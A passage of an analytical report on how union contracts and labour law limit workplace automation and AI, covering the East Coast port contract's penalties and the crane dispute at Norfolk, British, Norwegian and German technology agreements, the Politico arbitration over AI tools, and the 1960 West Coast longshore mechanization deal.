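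The audit right covers technology that "has completed the implementation procedure", so an employer that skips the procedure could argue that the union has no right to an audit. The union would answer that the same section sets a penalty for technology implemented in violation of Article XI, and that skipping the procedure is the most obvious violation. It could also file an ordinary grievance, but it would need some evidence to start with, and an audit would be the best way to get it.

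The contract also covers tolerated breaches. US labour arbitrators often treat a long-standing practice as evidence of what the parties meant, so a union that overlooks a breach for years may weaken its case. Article VIII provides that a deviation from the rules on who does which work "shall not constitute a waiver". Under a clause like this, an operator could not defend a gate merely by showing that nobody had objected to it.

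The clause makes an exception for deviations that a local union and a local employer have agreed to, and it does not require the agreement to be in writing. An employer could therefore claim that a local officer accepted its system in conversation years ago. The clause also refers only to the rules on who does which work, and not to the notice procedure in Article XI, so an employer might still argue that the union gave up its right to notice by repeatedly not objecting when new systems were introduced without it.

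In 2018 the two sides agreed to develop "a verifiable system for auditing jobs created by technology". The new contract reaffirms the commitment but still does not include such a system, so an employer can promise new jobs in its letter and the union has no agreed way to check later whether they exist.

### What $10,000 a day is worth

If an audit finds that an operator has implemented technology in violation of Article XI, the operator must pay $10,000 a day. The money goes to the local container royalty fund, which pays supplements to eligible dockworkers. Over a full year the penalty comes to $3.65 million.

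If a dockworker costs an employer $200,000 a year, the penalty equals the cost of about 18 jobs. At published rates, a dockworker costs about $165,000 a year, so the penalty equals about 22 jobs. That figure assumes 2,080 hours a year, or 40 hours a week, at the top basic wage of $60 an hour that applies from October 2028. It also includes benefit contributions of $19.15 per hour of container work, the rate in USMX's *SAGC District Contract* for the South Atlantic and Gulf Coast district. Overtime and payroll taxes would raise the cost of each job, so the penalty would cover fewer of them.

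A large terminal could plausibly save more than this. Staffing five posts around the clock all year would cost about $3.5 million at the same hourly rate, so a system that eliminated six such posts would save more than the penalty. The penalty also stays fixed while wages rise. Counting only the top basic wage, $3.65 million would pay for 39 full-time dockworkers in the contract's first year but only 28 in its last.

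These sums are correct only if the union is certain to catch the breach. If it has an even chance, the expected penalty falls by half, and a system that replaces a dozen workers becomes worth the risk. The sums also depend on the penalty running from the first day of the breach, which the contract does not specify. If it runs from that day, an operator that had used a forbidden system for two years would owe $7.3 million. If it runs only from the committee's written notice, the same operator could switch the system off on receiving the notice and owe almost nothing.

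For clerical work, a joint committee on jurisdiction, meaning which work belongs to the union, can also award actual damages. These can grow with the number of jobs lost, so an operator cannot treat them as a flat fee. However, the union would have to prove the loss, which a daily penalty does not require.

The stronger deterrent is the right to withhold labour. A terminal without dockworkers cannot load or unload ships, and its losses would quickly exceed $10,000 a day. But Article XI grants this right only if an operator in violation "refuses to acknowledge the violation". Read literally, this condition means an operator could admit the breach, pay every day and continue it.

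The grievance procedure partly closes this loophole. If an employer ignores a final decision against it, the ILA may refuse to work for that employer until it fully complies. But the union would first need a decision ordering the employer to stop, and until then the employer could keep the savings and pay the penalty.

The contract's no-strike clause lists the places where the contract permits a stoppage. It includes the subsection that bans AI in clerical work, although that subsection does not mention stoppages. The reference may be a drafting error, since the right to withhold labour over clerical technology appears two subsections earlier. As the text stands, the union could argue that it may stop work over a breach of the AI ban without waiting for an audit, though an employer would certainly contest that.

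### What the employers gained

West Coast dockworkers accepted new machinery in 1960 in return for pay and job guarantees, but the ILA entered the 2024 talks opposed even to semi-automation. The sharpest disagreement was over rail-mounted gantry cranes, which can stack containers in the yard more tightly than ordinary yard vehicles do.

The contract allows terminals to expand their use of these cranes and of similar ones on rubber tyres, and to operate them remotely. On new cranes, an ILA operator must control the horizontal and vertical movement of containers when the crane is serving a ship or a truck. Terminals must have at least one operator per machine when ship and truck operations run at the same time. When a terminal is working only ships, the two sides negotiate staffing locally.

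Rail-mounted cranes already in use keep their existing staffing. The contract calls this "red circle", a term for exempting something from a new rule. The exemption meant employers no longer risked a union challenge to equipment they had depended on for years.

Reports differ on how automated those older cranes are. The trade magazine Journal of Commerce (2024) described longshore workers operating them from offices, with one worker able to run several at once. gCaptain refers to "semi-automated and automated technologies" at the Port of Virginia. One worker can run several cranes only if the cranes do much of the moving themselves, so calling them "remotely operated" understates the automation. But they still have a human operator, which probably keeps them outside the contract's ban.

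The ILA had accepted rail-mounted gantry cranes before. *ILA targets rail-mounted gantry cranes amid impasse in port labor talks* (Angell, 2024) dates their use in Virginia to 2007, and the Journal of Commerce reported that the union agreed to the earlier installations. Sources told gCaptain that Daggett was trying to stop cranes he and his committee had previously approved. A union can reasonably change its mind as such machines spread, but its earlier agreement makes it hard to call them a breach.

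The staffing rule for new cranes could be worth a lot to the union. If a terminal had 36 new cranes and one worker could run four, it would need nine workers per shift, but the contract requires 36 when all the cranes are serving ships and trucks together. At 2028 rates, the extra 27 jobs would cost about $4.4 million a year for a single daily shift. A terminal that ignored the rule could therefore save more than the $3.65 million penalty, although it would save less if some of the cranes were usually idle.

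The contract may also leave room for automation between ship visits. The rule on operator control mentions loading and unloading vessels and serving trucks, but not rearranging containers within the stack. An employer might argue that its new cranes can rearrange containers by themselves at night. The union could answer that a crane working alone is "devoid of human interaction", at least during those hours.

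The employers' main argument for the cranes was lack of space. USMX's *How Port Modernization Is Critical to Supporting the Future* (2024) argues that most ports have no new land available, so they can handle more cargo only by stacking it more densely. The Journal of Commerce (2024) reported in October that carriers also feared that if they gave up the right to automate, they might never get it back.

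The shortage of land is a good reason for denser stacking, which the contract allows, but a weaker reason for removing the operators. An appendix to the contract states that people using cameras and anti-sway controls can place containers about two inches apart, with precision comparable to automation. This claim was negotiated rather than tested, but the employers signed it.

Critics of the limits also point to speed. The New York Sun's *Longshoremen Union Sues To Block Efforts To Improve Automation, Efficiency* contrasts about 58 containers an hour at New York and New Jersey with averages of 79 to 113 at some automated Asian ports. It attributes the gap to the union's staffing rules. The comparison does not separate automation from other differences, such as ship size and the number of cranes per ship. The article also mentions a union-funded 2022 study that found no gains in efficiency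 or productivity from port automation. Neither the comparison nor the study settles how much the limits reduce efficiency.

### The dispute at Norfolk

In August 2025, in an early test of the new labor contract, the ILA sued the Virginia Port Authority, the state agency that runs the Port of Virginia, and its chief executive. The port is installing 36 semi-automated stacking cranes at its Norfolk terminal under a separate $150 million contract, and the union alleged that it was doing so without the consultation that the labor contract requires. In its complaint, the union called Virginia "the most resistant" of all the East and Gulf coast ports to the technology rules and asked for an injunction against further installation, The New York Sun reported.

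The timing complicates the claim that Virginia broke the rule on notice before purchase. According to gCaptain, the port announced in 2023, before the new contract existed, that it was going ahead with the purchase. The first crane had arrived by April 2025, shortly after the parties signed. The port could argue that it could not have given notice under a rule that did not yet exist. But the crane provisions cover machines deployed after the signing, and the 2018 settlement already required agreement before an employer introduced semi-automated equipment.

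A federal judge dismissed the case in February 2026 without reaching those arguments. The dismissal was on largely technical grounds and left the union free to file again, according to Chirls in *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation*. Virginia law prohibits state agencies from bargaining with unions, so the authority has a separate operating company that employs the dockworkers and belongs to USMX. The authority argued that it did not have to recognise the contract because the operating company was the employer.

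World Port Development's *Lawsuit against Virginia Port over automation brought by longshore union dismissed* (2026) states that the judge acknowledged the facts in the union's complaint, including the failure to consult. This is not a finding that the port broke the contract, because a US court deciding whether to dismiss a case at this stage normally assumes the complaint's factual claims are true without hearing evidence on them.

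The port's structure creates a problem that better monitoring would not solve. Angell, in *ILA suing Virginia port, chief executive over rollout of new rail cranes*, reported the union's claim that the port authority was influencing the terminal operator. If the authority chooses the equipment and the operator signs the union contract, the duty to give notice before purchase falls on a company that may not control the purchase. The $10,000 penalty also applies to the operator. The union could still take the operator to arbitration, but an award might not bind the authority.

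The Maritime Executive's *Port of Virginia North Berth Progresses with Arrival of New RTGs* (2026) reported in November that a ship had brought six more rail-mounted cranes to the Port of Virginia. Each delivery raises the cost of removing the cranes, which makes a removal order less likely even if the union eventually wins.

No audit or arbitration award under Article XI appears to have become public by early December 2026. Unpublished ones may exist, because the auditor reports to the joint committee and the article does not require anyone to publish the result. A local that suspects a breach at its own terminal therefore has no public ruling on how much human work keeps a machine from being "devoid of human interaction", or on which day the penalty begins.

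## Who settles a dispute, and how quickly

A union that finds a breach still needs someone with the power to end it. When a tool has a short useful life, whether the employer may keep running it until the ruling can matter more than the ruling itself. Journalists at Politico won an arbitration over two AI tools in November 2025. The last reported use of one tool was almost 14 months before the ruling, and the other apparently stayed on sale for six months after it.

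### Four rights and their defaults

A negotiated limit can give the other side a right to be informed, to be consulted, to refuse consent, or to seek a binding decision from an outside party. Each right determines what happens if the parties fail to agree.

| Right | What the employer must do | Default if talks fail |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Tell the union about the technology | The employer goes ahead |
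| Consultation | Hear the union's views, or bargain in good faith, before acting | The employer goes ahead once the talks are over |
| Consent | Obtain the union's agreement | The technology waits |
| Binding outside decision | Accept the ruling of an arbitrator, board or court | Depends on whether the technology may run before the ruling |

American-style bargaining is similar to consultation, because the employer must negotiate honestly but does not have to reach agreement. Consent is the strongest right for a union that wants to keep a technology out, because the union can refuse. But few employers will agree to an unlimited veto. They are more likely to let an outside party decide disputes, which also helps the union if management stalls.

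Labour lawyers distinguish rights disputes, which are about what a contract means or whether someone broke it, from interests disputes, which are about what its terms should be. Most US grievance arbitration covers only rights. An arbitrator can rule that a union never received the notice its contract promised, but cannot decide whether the technology is a good idea. The new port contract also lets an arbitrator set the terms on which a terminal may use a machine. The terminal cannot use the machine until the process ends, which can take about seven months. The actors' arbitration over synthetic performers is formally about rights, but its standard of "significant additional value" is so loose that the arbitrator has almost as much freedom as the one at the ports.

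### Britain's new technology agreements

British unions began negotiating "new technology agreements" in the late 1970s, as microprocessors reached offices and factories. In 1979 their national federation, the Trades Union Congress, advised them that "change must be by agreement", according to Maree (1984), in *Trade Unions, Redundancies and New Technology Agreements*. The government declined to legislate, and a minister told Parliament that such agreements were "best left to negotiation between employers and trade unions" (Hansard, 1979). As with other British collective agreements, unions generally could not sue to enforce them.

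In 1982 the Labour Research Department, a research body close to the unions, examined 225 of the agreements and 163 questionnaires from workplaces. Maree reports that over half of the agreements allowed further installations only with union consent or once the negotiating procedure was exhausted. The figure combines these two conditions, although a deadlock blocks the machine under the first, while under the second the employer can install the machine without agreement once the procedure is exhausted.

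In a typical clause of the weaker type, the company promised not to introduce new technology, and the union promised not to take industrial action, until the procedures had been "fully exhausted". After that the employer could install the machine and the union could strike, so the outcome depended on which of them could better withstand a stoppage. The General and Municipal Workers' Union drafted a model agreement with a stronger default. Any disagreement restored the previous working practices, and the change could not proceed until both sides agreed.

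In the survey, office employers had introduced new technology without consultation in only a third of cases. But about a third of workplaces reported job losses from the technology, even though more than half of the agreements contained job security clauses that were counted as meaningful in the survey. These losses don't prove widespread breach, because the most common promise, in 26% of agreements, was to make no compulsory redundancies, and an employer could keep it while leaving vacancies unfilled. Only 8% promised no job losses at all. The survey also provides little evidence about factories, since just eight of the 225 agreements came from manual work.

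Other evaluations were less favourable. John Bratton and Jeremy Waddington, whose analysis Maree summarises, pointed out that companies made investment decisions centrally while unions negotiated at plant level. A local union could therefore have a right to discuss a machine that head office had already chosen. Markey, in *New Technology, the Economy and the Unions in Britain*, concluded that most unions treated the agreements as productivity deals, in which workers accept new methods in return for benefits such as higher pay, although the TUC had wanted the agreements to extend industrial democracy.

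By the mid-1980s open conflict was rare. NZPA-Reuter's *Technology accepted by British, says survey* reports that the Policy Studies Institute studied 1,200 manufacturing workplaces and called acceptance of new technology "a non-problem". Many workers may have liked the new equipment. Unions also had less leverage than in 1979, because unemployment had passed three million and a right that depends on the threat of a strike is weaker when workers are afraid to strike.

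### Norway's data agreements

Norway's main union federation, LO, and the employers' confederation, N.A.F., signed a national agreement on computer systems in 1975. It grew out of computer scientist Kristen Nygaard's work with the Iron and Metal Workers' Union. Employers had to explain planned systems to union representatives in language non-specialists could understand. Employees could elect their own representative for computing, known as the data shop steward, but management kept the final decision.

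The surrounding rules made the right to information and discussion easier to enforce in Norway than in Britain. Under LO and N.A.F.'s *Basic Agreement of 1982* (1982), either side could make a written demand for talks, and the other had to hold them within eight days. If talks failed, the Labour Court settled disputes over what a collective agreement meant. The same section prohibited strikes and other stoppages while an agreement was in force. A Norwegian union could therefore get a quick meeting, and eventually a binding ruling on whether the employer had informed it properly. But if management had properly discussed a system, the union could not block it through the court or by striking.

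Studies of Norwegian workplaces decades later suggest that representatives do not use all the rights they have. Eurofound, the EU agency for research on working life, reports a survey that found many tools unused at local level, including rights from collective agreements. Representatives in retail, hotels and restaurants had the fewest meetings with employers. *Trade unions, digitalisation and country effects* (Lloyd and Payne, 2023) cites research that found unions had a weak role in digitalisation in Norwegian retail and hospitality, in some ways similar to Britain. But in the public sector, Lloyd and Payne (2025) found some promising cases among unions of hospital administrative workers. Norwegian law and national agreements cover weakly organised industries too, so the difference probably depends on whether a workplace has enough union members and active representatives to ask for meetings.

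### The German works council

Employees at a German workplace can elect a works council, which represents the whole staff and is legally separate from any union. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's consent before it introduces or uses technical equipment designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has held since the 1970s that this covers any equipment capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Most workplace software logs who did what and when, so a right that once concerned time clocks and cameras now gives councils a say over much of the software a company uses.

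If the two sides deadlock, either can take the matter to a conciliation board. Each side appoints the same number of members, and the two sides agree on a neutral chair or ask a labour court to appoint one. The chair abstains from the first vote and, if it produces no majority, votes in a second. The board's decision has the force of an agreement between employer and council. Either side can challenge it in court within two weeks for exceeding the board's discretion. The employer pays for the process.

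Suppose a call centre wants software that scores every conversation staff have with customers, and the works council refuses. The board might permit the software but prohibit managers from using individual scores in dismissals and require the company to delete the scores after 30 days. The company would get its system on terms it had rejected in the talks. Until the board decides, the software must stay off. If management switches it on early, the council can ask a labour court to order the company to stop, a right the Federal Labour Court recognised in 1994.

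This default gives the employer in Germany a reason to settle quickly, because it cannot use the software while the deadlock lasts. It therefore has an interest in convening the board, which the law provides because works councils may not strike, and in offering terms the council might accept. In a US grievance over a tool that is already running, by contrast, the employer benefits from every postponement.

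The right is much narrower than a veto over AI. If new software threatens jobs without monitoring anyone, a council in a company with more than 20 employees can insist on consultation about major changes. The conciliation board can impose compensation for the staff who lose out, but it cannot prohibit the change. Only a minority of German workplaces have a council.

An early case about generative AI showed a limit of the monitoring right. A company let its staff use ChatGPT in a web browser, through accounts they opened themselves, and published guidelines for doing so. The works council asked the Hamburg labour court to block access. In January 2024 the court refused, because the employer could not see what the accounts recorded and so could not use the records to monitor anyone. Company accounts with logs that managers could read would probably have required the council's consent. The ruling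 therefore leaves the council with less control over use through personal accounts than over a system the company runs itself.

In July 2024 the Federal Labour Court interpreted monitoring broadly, holding that the consent rule covered headsets that let a retailer's managers listen to staff conversations, even though nobody recorded them. The local council that had sued still lost, because the right to consent belonged to the company-wide council.

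German legislators also addressed the councils' lack of expertise. Since 2021, a council that has to assess AI has been able to bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense without first proving that it needs one. The council and the employer must still agree on the expert and the fee.

### Two AI tools at Politico

The PEN Guild, which represents journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News, ratified its first contract in 2024. Management had to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). If the company or its employees used AI "to supplement or assist in their newsgathering", that use had to comply with Politico's ethical standards and "involve human oversight", as quoted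 in Techdirt's *Politico Management Insists “AI” Shouldn’t Be Held To Any Sort Of Human*. *AI in Court*, published by Boston DSA, a socialist group sympathetic to the union, adds that the contract provided extra severance for AI-related layoffs. None of these terms let the union refuse a tool outright.

Politico first used AI to publish live summaries during the Democratic National Convention in August 2024, and did so again for the vice-presidential debate on 1 October. One summary contained the phrase "criminal migrants", which the newsroom's style rules barred, according to NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025). The union alleged that somebody then removed errors without publishing the usual correction.

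In March 2025, Politico launched Report Builder, a tool it had developed with Capitol AI for subscribers to Politico Pro, its policy service. A subscriber typed in a request, and the software searched what Politico Pro described as a library of over a million articles, analyses and legislative texts, then assembled a report. MediaPost's *Politico Unveils Policy Intelligence Tools For Professionals* quotes a Politico executive who promised that the wider set of tools would save subscribers time and help them make "more informed decisions". The union found reports stating that Roe v. Wade, the abortion ruling the Supreme Court overturned in 2022, was still law. Other reports contained invented lobbying causes for groups that do not exist.

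In Politico's main defence, Joe Schatz, its deputy editor-in-chief, testified that newsroom standards did not apply to Report Builder because it sat "outside the newsroom": product and engineering teams had built it, and editorial staff did not review its output. Roush (2025) reported this in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*, drawing on a Nieman Lab article about the hearing transcript. MediaPost's *AI Fail* quotes Schatz as saying he would not publish a report as an article "because it's not an article".

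The argument had some basis in the text. A subscriber who orders a report is arguably not gathering news, and the oversight clause mentions newsgathering by Politico or its employees. But the clause also lists the "organization" of information as an example of newsgathering, and Report Builder organised the newsroom's own work. Schatz's reasoning would also let a company escape the duty of human oversight by keeping humans away from the tool. The defence was harder to make for the live summaries, which appeared on the homepage. MediaPost describes that tool as subject to editorial control but so fast that editors could barely keep up.

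On 26 November 2025 the arbitrator ruled for the union on both products, finding that Politico had failed to give notice or bargain over either. According to NewsGuild, the summaries had appeared in prominent positions without human editing, and Report Builder had produced 500-word reports with "glaring errors" and no editorial review. Most published detail of the award comes from the union, but Politico's chief executive and global editor-in-chief did not dispute the findings in their statement to staff. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'* (Ponsford, 2025) printed the statement in full. In it, they said they respected the decision and would follow through on their commitments, and that the company "must adapt quickly". Poynter, a journalism institute, also reported the ruling as finding that Politico had launched the products without notifying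 and consulting the union.

The arbitrator wrote in the award that AI, "as used in these instances, cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". A publisher with a more accurate tool could cite the word "yet" to argue that this reasoning no longer applies. The finding on notice, however, does not depend on the software's quality. Politico would have owed the union 60 days' warning even of a flawless product if it materially affected members' duties or could have led to layoffs.

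The two sides then negotiated over the remedy for almost six months. On 22 May 2026 Politico agreed to shut down Report Builder and never to revive the live summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. The notice clause alone could not have achieved this, since Politico might have launched both tools after giving notice and bargaining in good faith. The oversight clause probably explains the stronger outcome. An editor could check a few homepage summaries, but checking every report would have made Report Builder much less appealing, because it promised results in moments.

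### What 21 months of delay meant

The union first complained in August 2024, the month of the convention. It later described the August grievances as covering both products, but Report Builder did not go live until the following March, so the union must have either objected before that launch or challenged it afterward. The table counts from the convention's opening day because the exact date of the first grievance is not public.

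| Date | Event | Days elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August 2024 | Convention opens; first grievance later that month | 0 |
| 1 October 2024 | Politico uses live summaries for the vice-presidential debate | 43 |
| March 2025 | Report Builder goes live | 194–224 |
| 11 July 2025 | Arbitration hearing | 326 |
| 26 November 2025 | Arbitrator's ruling | 464 |
| 22 May 2026 | Agreement to shut down both tools | 641 |

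The live summaries covered a four-day convention and one debate. The debate came more than a month after the union had objected, so filing a grievance did not prevent a repeat. The ruling came 421 days after the debate. The promise not to revive the feature protects journalists at future events, but it could not restore the bargaining they should have had before the 2024 election.

Report Builder had been running for 240 to 270 days when the arbitrator ruled against Politico. If it stayed available until the shutdown agreement, as the union's wording implies, it ran for at least 417 days, about 42% of them after the ruling.

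A dismissal at The Washington Post is a useful comparison because the same local union represents staff there. The paper fired the opinion writer Karen Attiah on 11 September 2025, and the arbitration hearing took place on 4 June 2026 (Fortune, 2026). On 20 August, the arbitrator ordered the Post to reinstate her with full back pay and lost benefits (Williams, 2026, *Washington Post ordered to reinstate Black opinion writer fired after Charlie Kirk*). That was still slow, at 343 days after the firing, but the back pay the Post owed grew with every month of delay. NewsGuild mentions no damages in its account of the Politico settlement.

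### When the remedy rewards the breach

An arbitrator who finds that an employer skipped a required negotiation may simply order it to negotiate, which can be cheaper for the employer than keeping the promise. Suppose a publisher expects a new AI product to earn $50,000 a month. The contract requires two months' notice, and bargaining would take another month, so complying costs $150,000 in postponed income. The publisher launches immediately. A year later the union wins, and the arbitrator orders the publisher to switch the product off for three months while it gives notice and bargains. The publisher loses the same $150,000, but it has put off the loss by a year.

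That outcome assumes the union wins. If there is only a 50% chance that the union notices the breach, pursues it and wins, the publisher's expected loss is $75,000, half the cost of compliance. For a breach to be as expensive on average as compliance, the order would need to include a further $150,000 in damages. If the arbitrator lets the product keep running during the talks, the publisher avoids even the $75,000 loss.

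The union also gains less from bargaining late, which is why dockworkers bargain before a terminal buys its equipment. Once a product has customers, management has another reason to resist changing it. In a marketing case study, Capitol AI claimed that Report Builder was already influencing conversations about subscription renewals and that Politico's sales teams were discussing the "upcoming feature" with clients. If this is accurate, some clients heard about the tool before its launch, while the union never received the formal notice it was owed.

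Interim orders change the calculation by stopping the income while the dispute continues. They are the only useful remedy for something like the convention summaries, because no arbitrator could have heard the case in four days. Under the British model agreement, an objection automatically restored the old practice. US unions without such a clause have to ask a federal court to preserve the existing situation until the arbitrator rules. Courts rarely agree, because federal law tightly restricts injunctions in labour disputes. The union generally has to prove that the employer's action would make the arbitration pointless. It might manage this if the employer were about to sell a plant, but would struggle if the employer were introducing software that could be switched off later.

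The best argument against a strong interim rule, one that makes every technology wait, is that a union could abuse it by objecting to everything. A deadline answers much of that argument because it limits how long a weak complaint can delay a harmless tool. A deadline would also have helped the Politico journalists. If their contract had required a hearing within 30 days of a grievance and a ruling within another 30, they would have had a decision on the convention summaries by the end of October 2024. That would have been too late for the debate but at least four months before Report Builder launched, and Politico would have known how an arbitrator read the notice clause.

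Damages for a missed negotiation are hard to calculate. No Politico journalist is known to have lost wages because of the summaries, and arbitrators usually compensate losses rather than punish employers. Nobody can prove what the union would have won in talks that never happened. The parties can avoid the problem by agreeing on a sum in advance, as the dockworkers did with their $10,000 a day. At a tenth of that rate, Report Builder would have cost Politico at least $417,000 by the date of the shutdown agreement. The sum would have kept rising during the six months of talks about the remedy, giving Politico a reason to finish them sooner.

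### Whether a US employer may act first

Where a contract has no AI clause, general labour law determines whether the employer must bargain before it acts. In *NLRB v. Katz* (1962), the Supreme Court held that a private employer may not change pay, hours or working conditions on its own while it is bargaining over them with a union. While a contract is in force, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) applies a similar rule to matters the contract leaves open. The union can give up this protection, and employers often argue that it did so by accepting a management-rights clause, which lists the decisions management may take alone.

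Suppose a newspaper's union contract reserves "methods of production" to management and never mentions software. The paper then introduces AI that drafts headlines. Under one legal test, the union keeps its right to bargain over the change unless it clearly and unmistakably waived that right. The phrase is probably too vague to meet that standard, so the paper would have to bargain first. Under a rival test, called contract coverage, the paper can act without bargaining if an ordinary reading of the clause includes the change. Drafting headlines is plausibly a method of production, so the paper could probably go ahead.

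The NLRB adopted contract coverage in 2019, in *MV Transportation*, and returned to the stricter waiver test in December 2024, in *Endurance Environmental Solutions*. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., favours contract coverage, and any employer that loses before the NLRB can appeal there. A union could therefore win before the NLRB and lose on appeal over the same clause. New appointees to the NLRB can also change the test again while a contract is in force.

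A specific notice clause avoids most of this uncertainty. Politico had promised 60 days' warning in writing, so it could hardly claim a general right to act alone. It had to argue that its tools fell outside the clause, which an arbitrator could decide from the contract and the facts.

The law also separates a business decision from its effects on workers. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an employer closing part of its business for purely economic reasons had to bargain over effects such as severance, but not over the closure itself. An employer can argue that adopting AI is a similar decision about the direction of the business. The union can reply that replacing employees' work with software is closer to subcontracting, which the Court required an employer to bargain over in 1964. The distinction matters because the usual remedy for failing to bargain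 over effects is small. Under the formula from *Transmarine* (1968), back pay starts shortly after the NLRB's decision, however old the breach is, and the minimum is two weeks' wages, so workers who wait three years for a decision may receive little more than that.

A union can also lose the right to bargain over a change if it receives proper notice and does not promptly ask to negotiate, because the NLRB may treat its silence as a waiver. Even if the union asks promptly, the employer may not respond. Poynter reported that the union at the Associated Press alleged the company had ignored a request to bargain over AI. A union in that position can file a charge with the NLRB, which Columbia Journalism Review described as underfunded and understaffed even before President Trump's shake-ups.

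The employer usually has the advantage of acting first. By long custom in US arbitration, employees are expected to follow a disputed instruction and file a grievance afterwards, unless following it would endanger them or break the law. If the contract also has a no-strike clause, as most do, the union normally cannot stop work to delay a new system. So unless the contract delays deployment until the dispute is settled, the employer can use the system in the meantime.

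Some employers refuse to include any AI rules in a contract. Management at the investigative newsroom ProPublica told Columbia Journalism Review that it was "just too soon to know exactly where these tools will end up". This is a fair objection to a multiyear rule about a particular product, but a much weaker one to a duty to notify and negotiate, like ZeniMax's, or to a rule that a new tool must wait until an arbitrator has heard both sides.

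## Limits given up in exchange for pay and job guarantees

A limit on automation can also end when the workers it protects agree to lift it in exchange for compensation from their employer. Neither side has broken a promise, so there are no grounds for a grievance. West Coast dockworkers made such a deal in 1960, and New York newspaper printers made one in 1974.

### The work rules the dockworkers gave up

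From the 1930s, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) built up rules on how employers could load and unload ships on the West Coast. A sling load, the bundle of cargo that a winch lifts aboard, could weigh no more than 2,100 pounds. Each ship's hold had a crew of eight, and often four rested while the other four worked. Longshoremen also had to unload cargo that arrived on a pallet and put it on another pallet before it went aboard, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977). Although these rules were about loads and crews, they also limited automation, because a forklift that can carry a whole pallet saves little work if men must unpack and repack the pallet first.

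Keesling (1979) writes in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* that the union's leaders decided informally in 1957 to let employers "buy out the property rights" that longshoremen had acquired through such rules. The employers had been offering to share the gains from mechanization. In 1960, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports, they instead offered a guaranteed wage in return for a free hand. The union accepted the principle, and the two sides spent the next months arguing over what the employers were buying and at what price.

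The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), signed on 18 October, let employers change methods and use labour-saving devices, and stated that no rule should require "the hiring of unnecessary men". The old sling limit remained only for loads that longshoremen built under the same conditions and with the same number of men as when the union negotiated it. The agreement ended double handling of pallets and cut the minimum crew in the hold from eight to four, although employers had to add two men to unload cargo by hand and four to load it by hand.

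The union kept a ban on "speed up", which the memorandum defined as an onerous workload on the individual worker. The definition expressly excluded extra output from machines, better organisation or the removal of work rules.

Under the memorandum, an employer introducing a new method had to discuss staffing with the union, but if the two sides could not agree at coast level, the employer could apply its own staffing until a ruling. Under the present East Coast port contract, by contrast, an employer cannot introduce new technology until the arbitrator rules.

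Employers did not always use their new freedom to buy machines. They could also raise output by having crews handle heavier loads, and longshoremen complained that some did. By 1963 the union's president, Harry Bridges, was demanding that employers mechanize faster. In June 1965 an arbitrator ordered them to supply more forklifts and winches, according to *Can a book written about the 1960s negotiations offer a path to...* (Air Freight News, 2023).

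### What the employers paid

The employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a jointly run fund. Including $1.5 million they had already contributed, the total was $29 million. The fund paid for early retirement, lump sums at normal retirement, and death and disability benefits. It also backed a weekly pay guarantee, which the union set at 35 hours. The deal barred layoffs caused by higher productivity.

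The guarantee covered only "present fully registered" men, known as Class A, and left out the probationary Class B men who worked beside them. It applied if the new methods reduced hours, but not if a slump in trade did. If the $5 million a year proved too little, benefits would shrink in proportion, so the workers bore the risk that machines would displace more labour than expected.

The fund also gave the employers leverage over the union. If the union or a local defied a ruling on the 1960 agreement or stopped work in violation of it, the employers could cut their payments by up to $13,650 a day, roughly one day's share of the annual $5 million. This penalty fell on the workers who had given up the limit, whereas today's East Coast contract imposes a daily penalty on an employer that installs technology improperly.

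Critics argue that the union settled for too little money. Carlsson, in *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, estimates that the first contract saved the industry about $200 million. Keesling cites a lower estimate of $120 million in net gains to employers. The $29 million fund was between an eighth and a quarter of the gain, depending on which estimate is right and whether it already deducts the fund.

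But the fund was only part of what longshoremen received. Keesling's table of Pacific Coast productivity lets readers compare output with pay under the first two contracts.

| Change over the period | 1960–1966 | 1966–1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Tons handled per hour of work | +40% | +71% |
| Labour cost per hour | +43% | +18% |
| Labour cost per ton | +2% | −31% |

Under the first contract, hourly labour cost rose about as fast as hourly output, so employers paid almost the same for labour on each ton in 1966 as in 1960. Under the second, most of the gain in output went to lowering employers' costs. Keesling warns that the figures are crude because the mix of cargo changed. Pay would also have risen somewhat without the deal, and employers saved money in other ways, for instance because ships spent less time in port. Even so, the longshoremen appear to have done well out of the first contract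 and much less well out of the second, which covered the years when containers spread.

### A guarantee that ended too early

The weekly guarantee was never used under the first contract. Trade boomed, and total hours worked rose from 23.8 million in 1960 to 26.7 million in 1966. Average hours never fell below 35 a week, so by June 1966 the fund had an unspent $13 million. The two sides agreed to divide it among eligible longshoremen, who received $1,223 each. Only men who were fully registered in June 1960 and still active in June 1966 were eligible, so someone who became fully registered in 1961 received nothing after five years of working under the new rules.

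The 1966 contract dropped the guarantee. Employers promised $34.5 million over five years, and the lump sum for men who retired at 62 or later after 25 years' service rose from $7,920 to $13,000. These terms suited the many workers near retirement. Giving up the guarantee was an understandable mistake, since after six years it seemed to be worth nothing. Hours then fell by 26% in four years, to 19.7 million in 1970.

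In July 1971 the longshoremen's union, the ILWU, began its first major strike since 1948. The main issues were a new work guarantee, wages, who would pack and unpack containers, and "steady men", skilled operators whom employers hired full-time. The union's hiring halls had divided work equally, and Boyden, in *Why the 1971-72 ILWU Strike Failed*, argues that the use of steady men left most other longshoremen with three days' work a week. Boyden is a harsh critic of Harry Bridges, the union's president, but he identifies real weaknesses in the strike: the union had no strike fund, it kept loading military cargo, and its Canadian members handled freight diverted from US ports.

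The strike lasted 134 days, with a break while a court order was in force. The settlement of February 1972 guaranteed Class A men 36 hours' pay a week and Class B men 18. It helped fund the guarantee with a tax of $1 a ton on containers that workers outside the union packed or unpacked within 50 miles of a port. A federal Pay Board then cut the first-year increase in pay and benefits from 20.9% to 14.9%.

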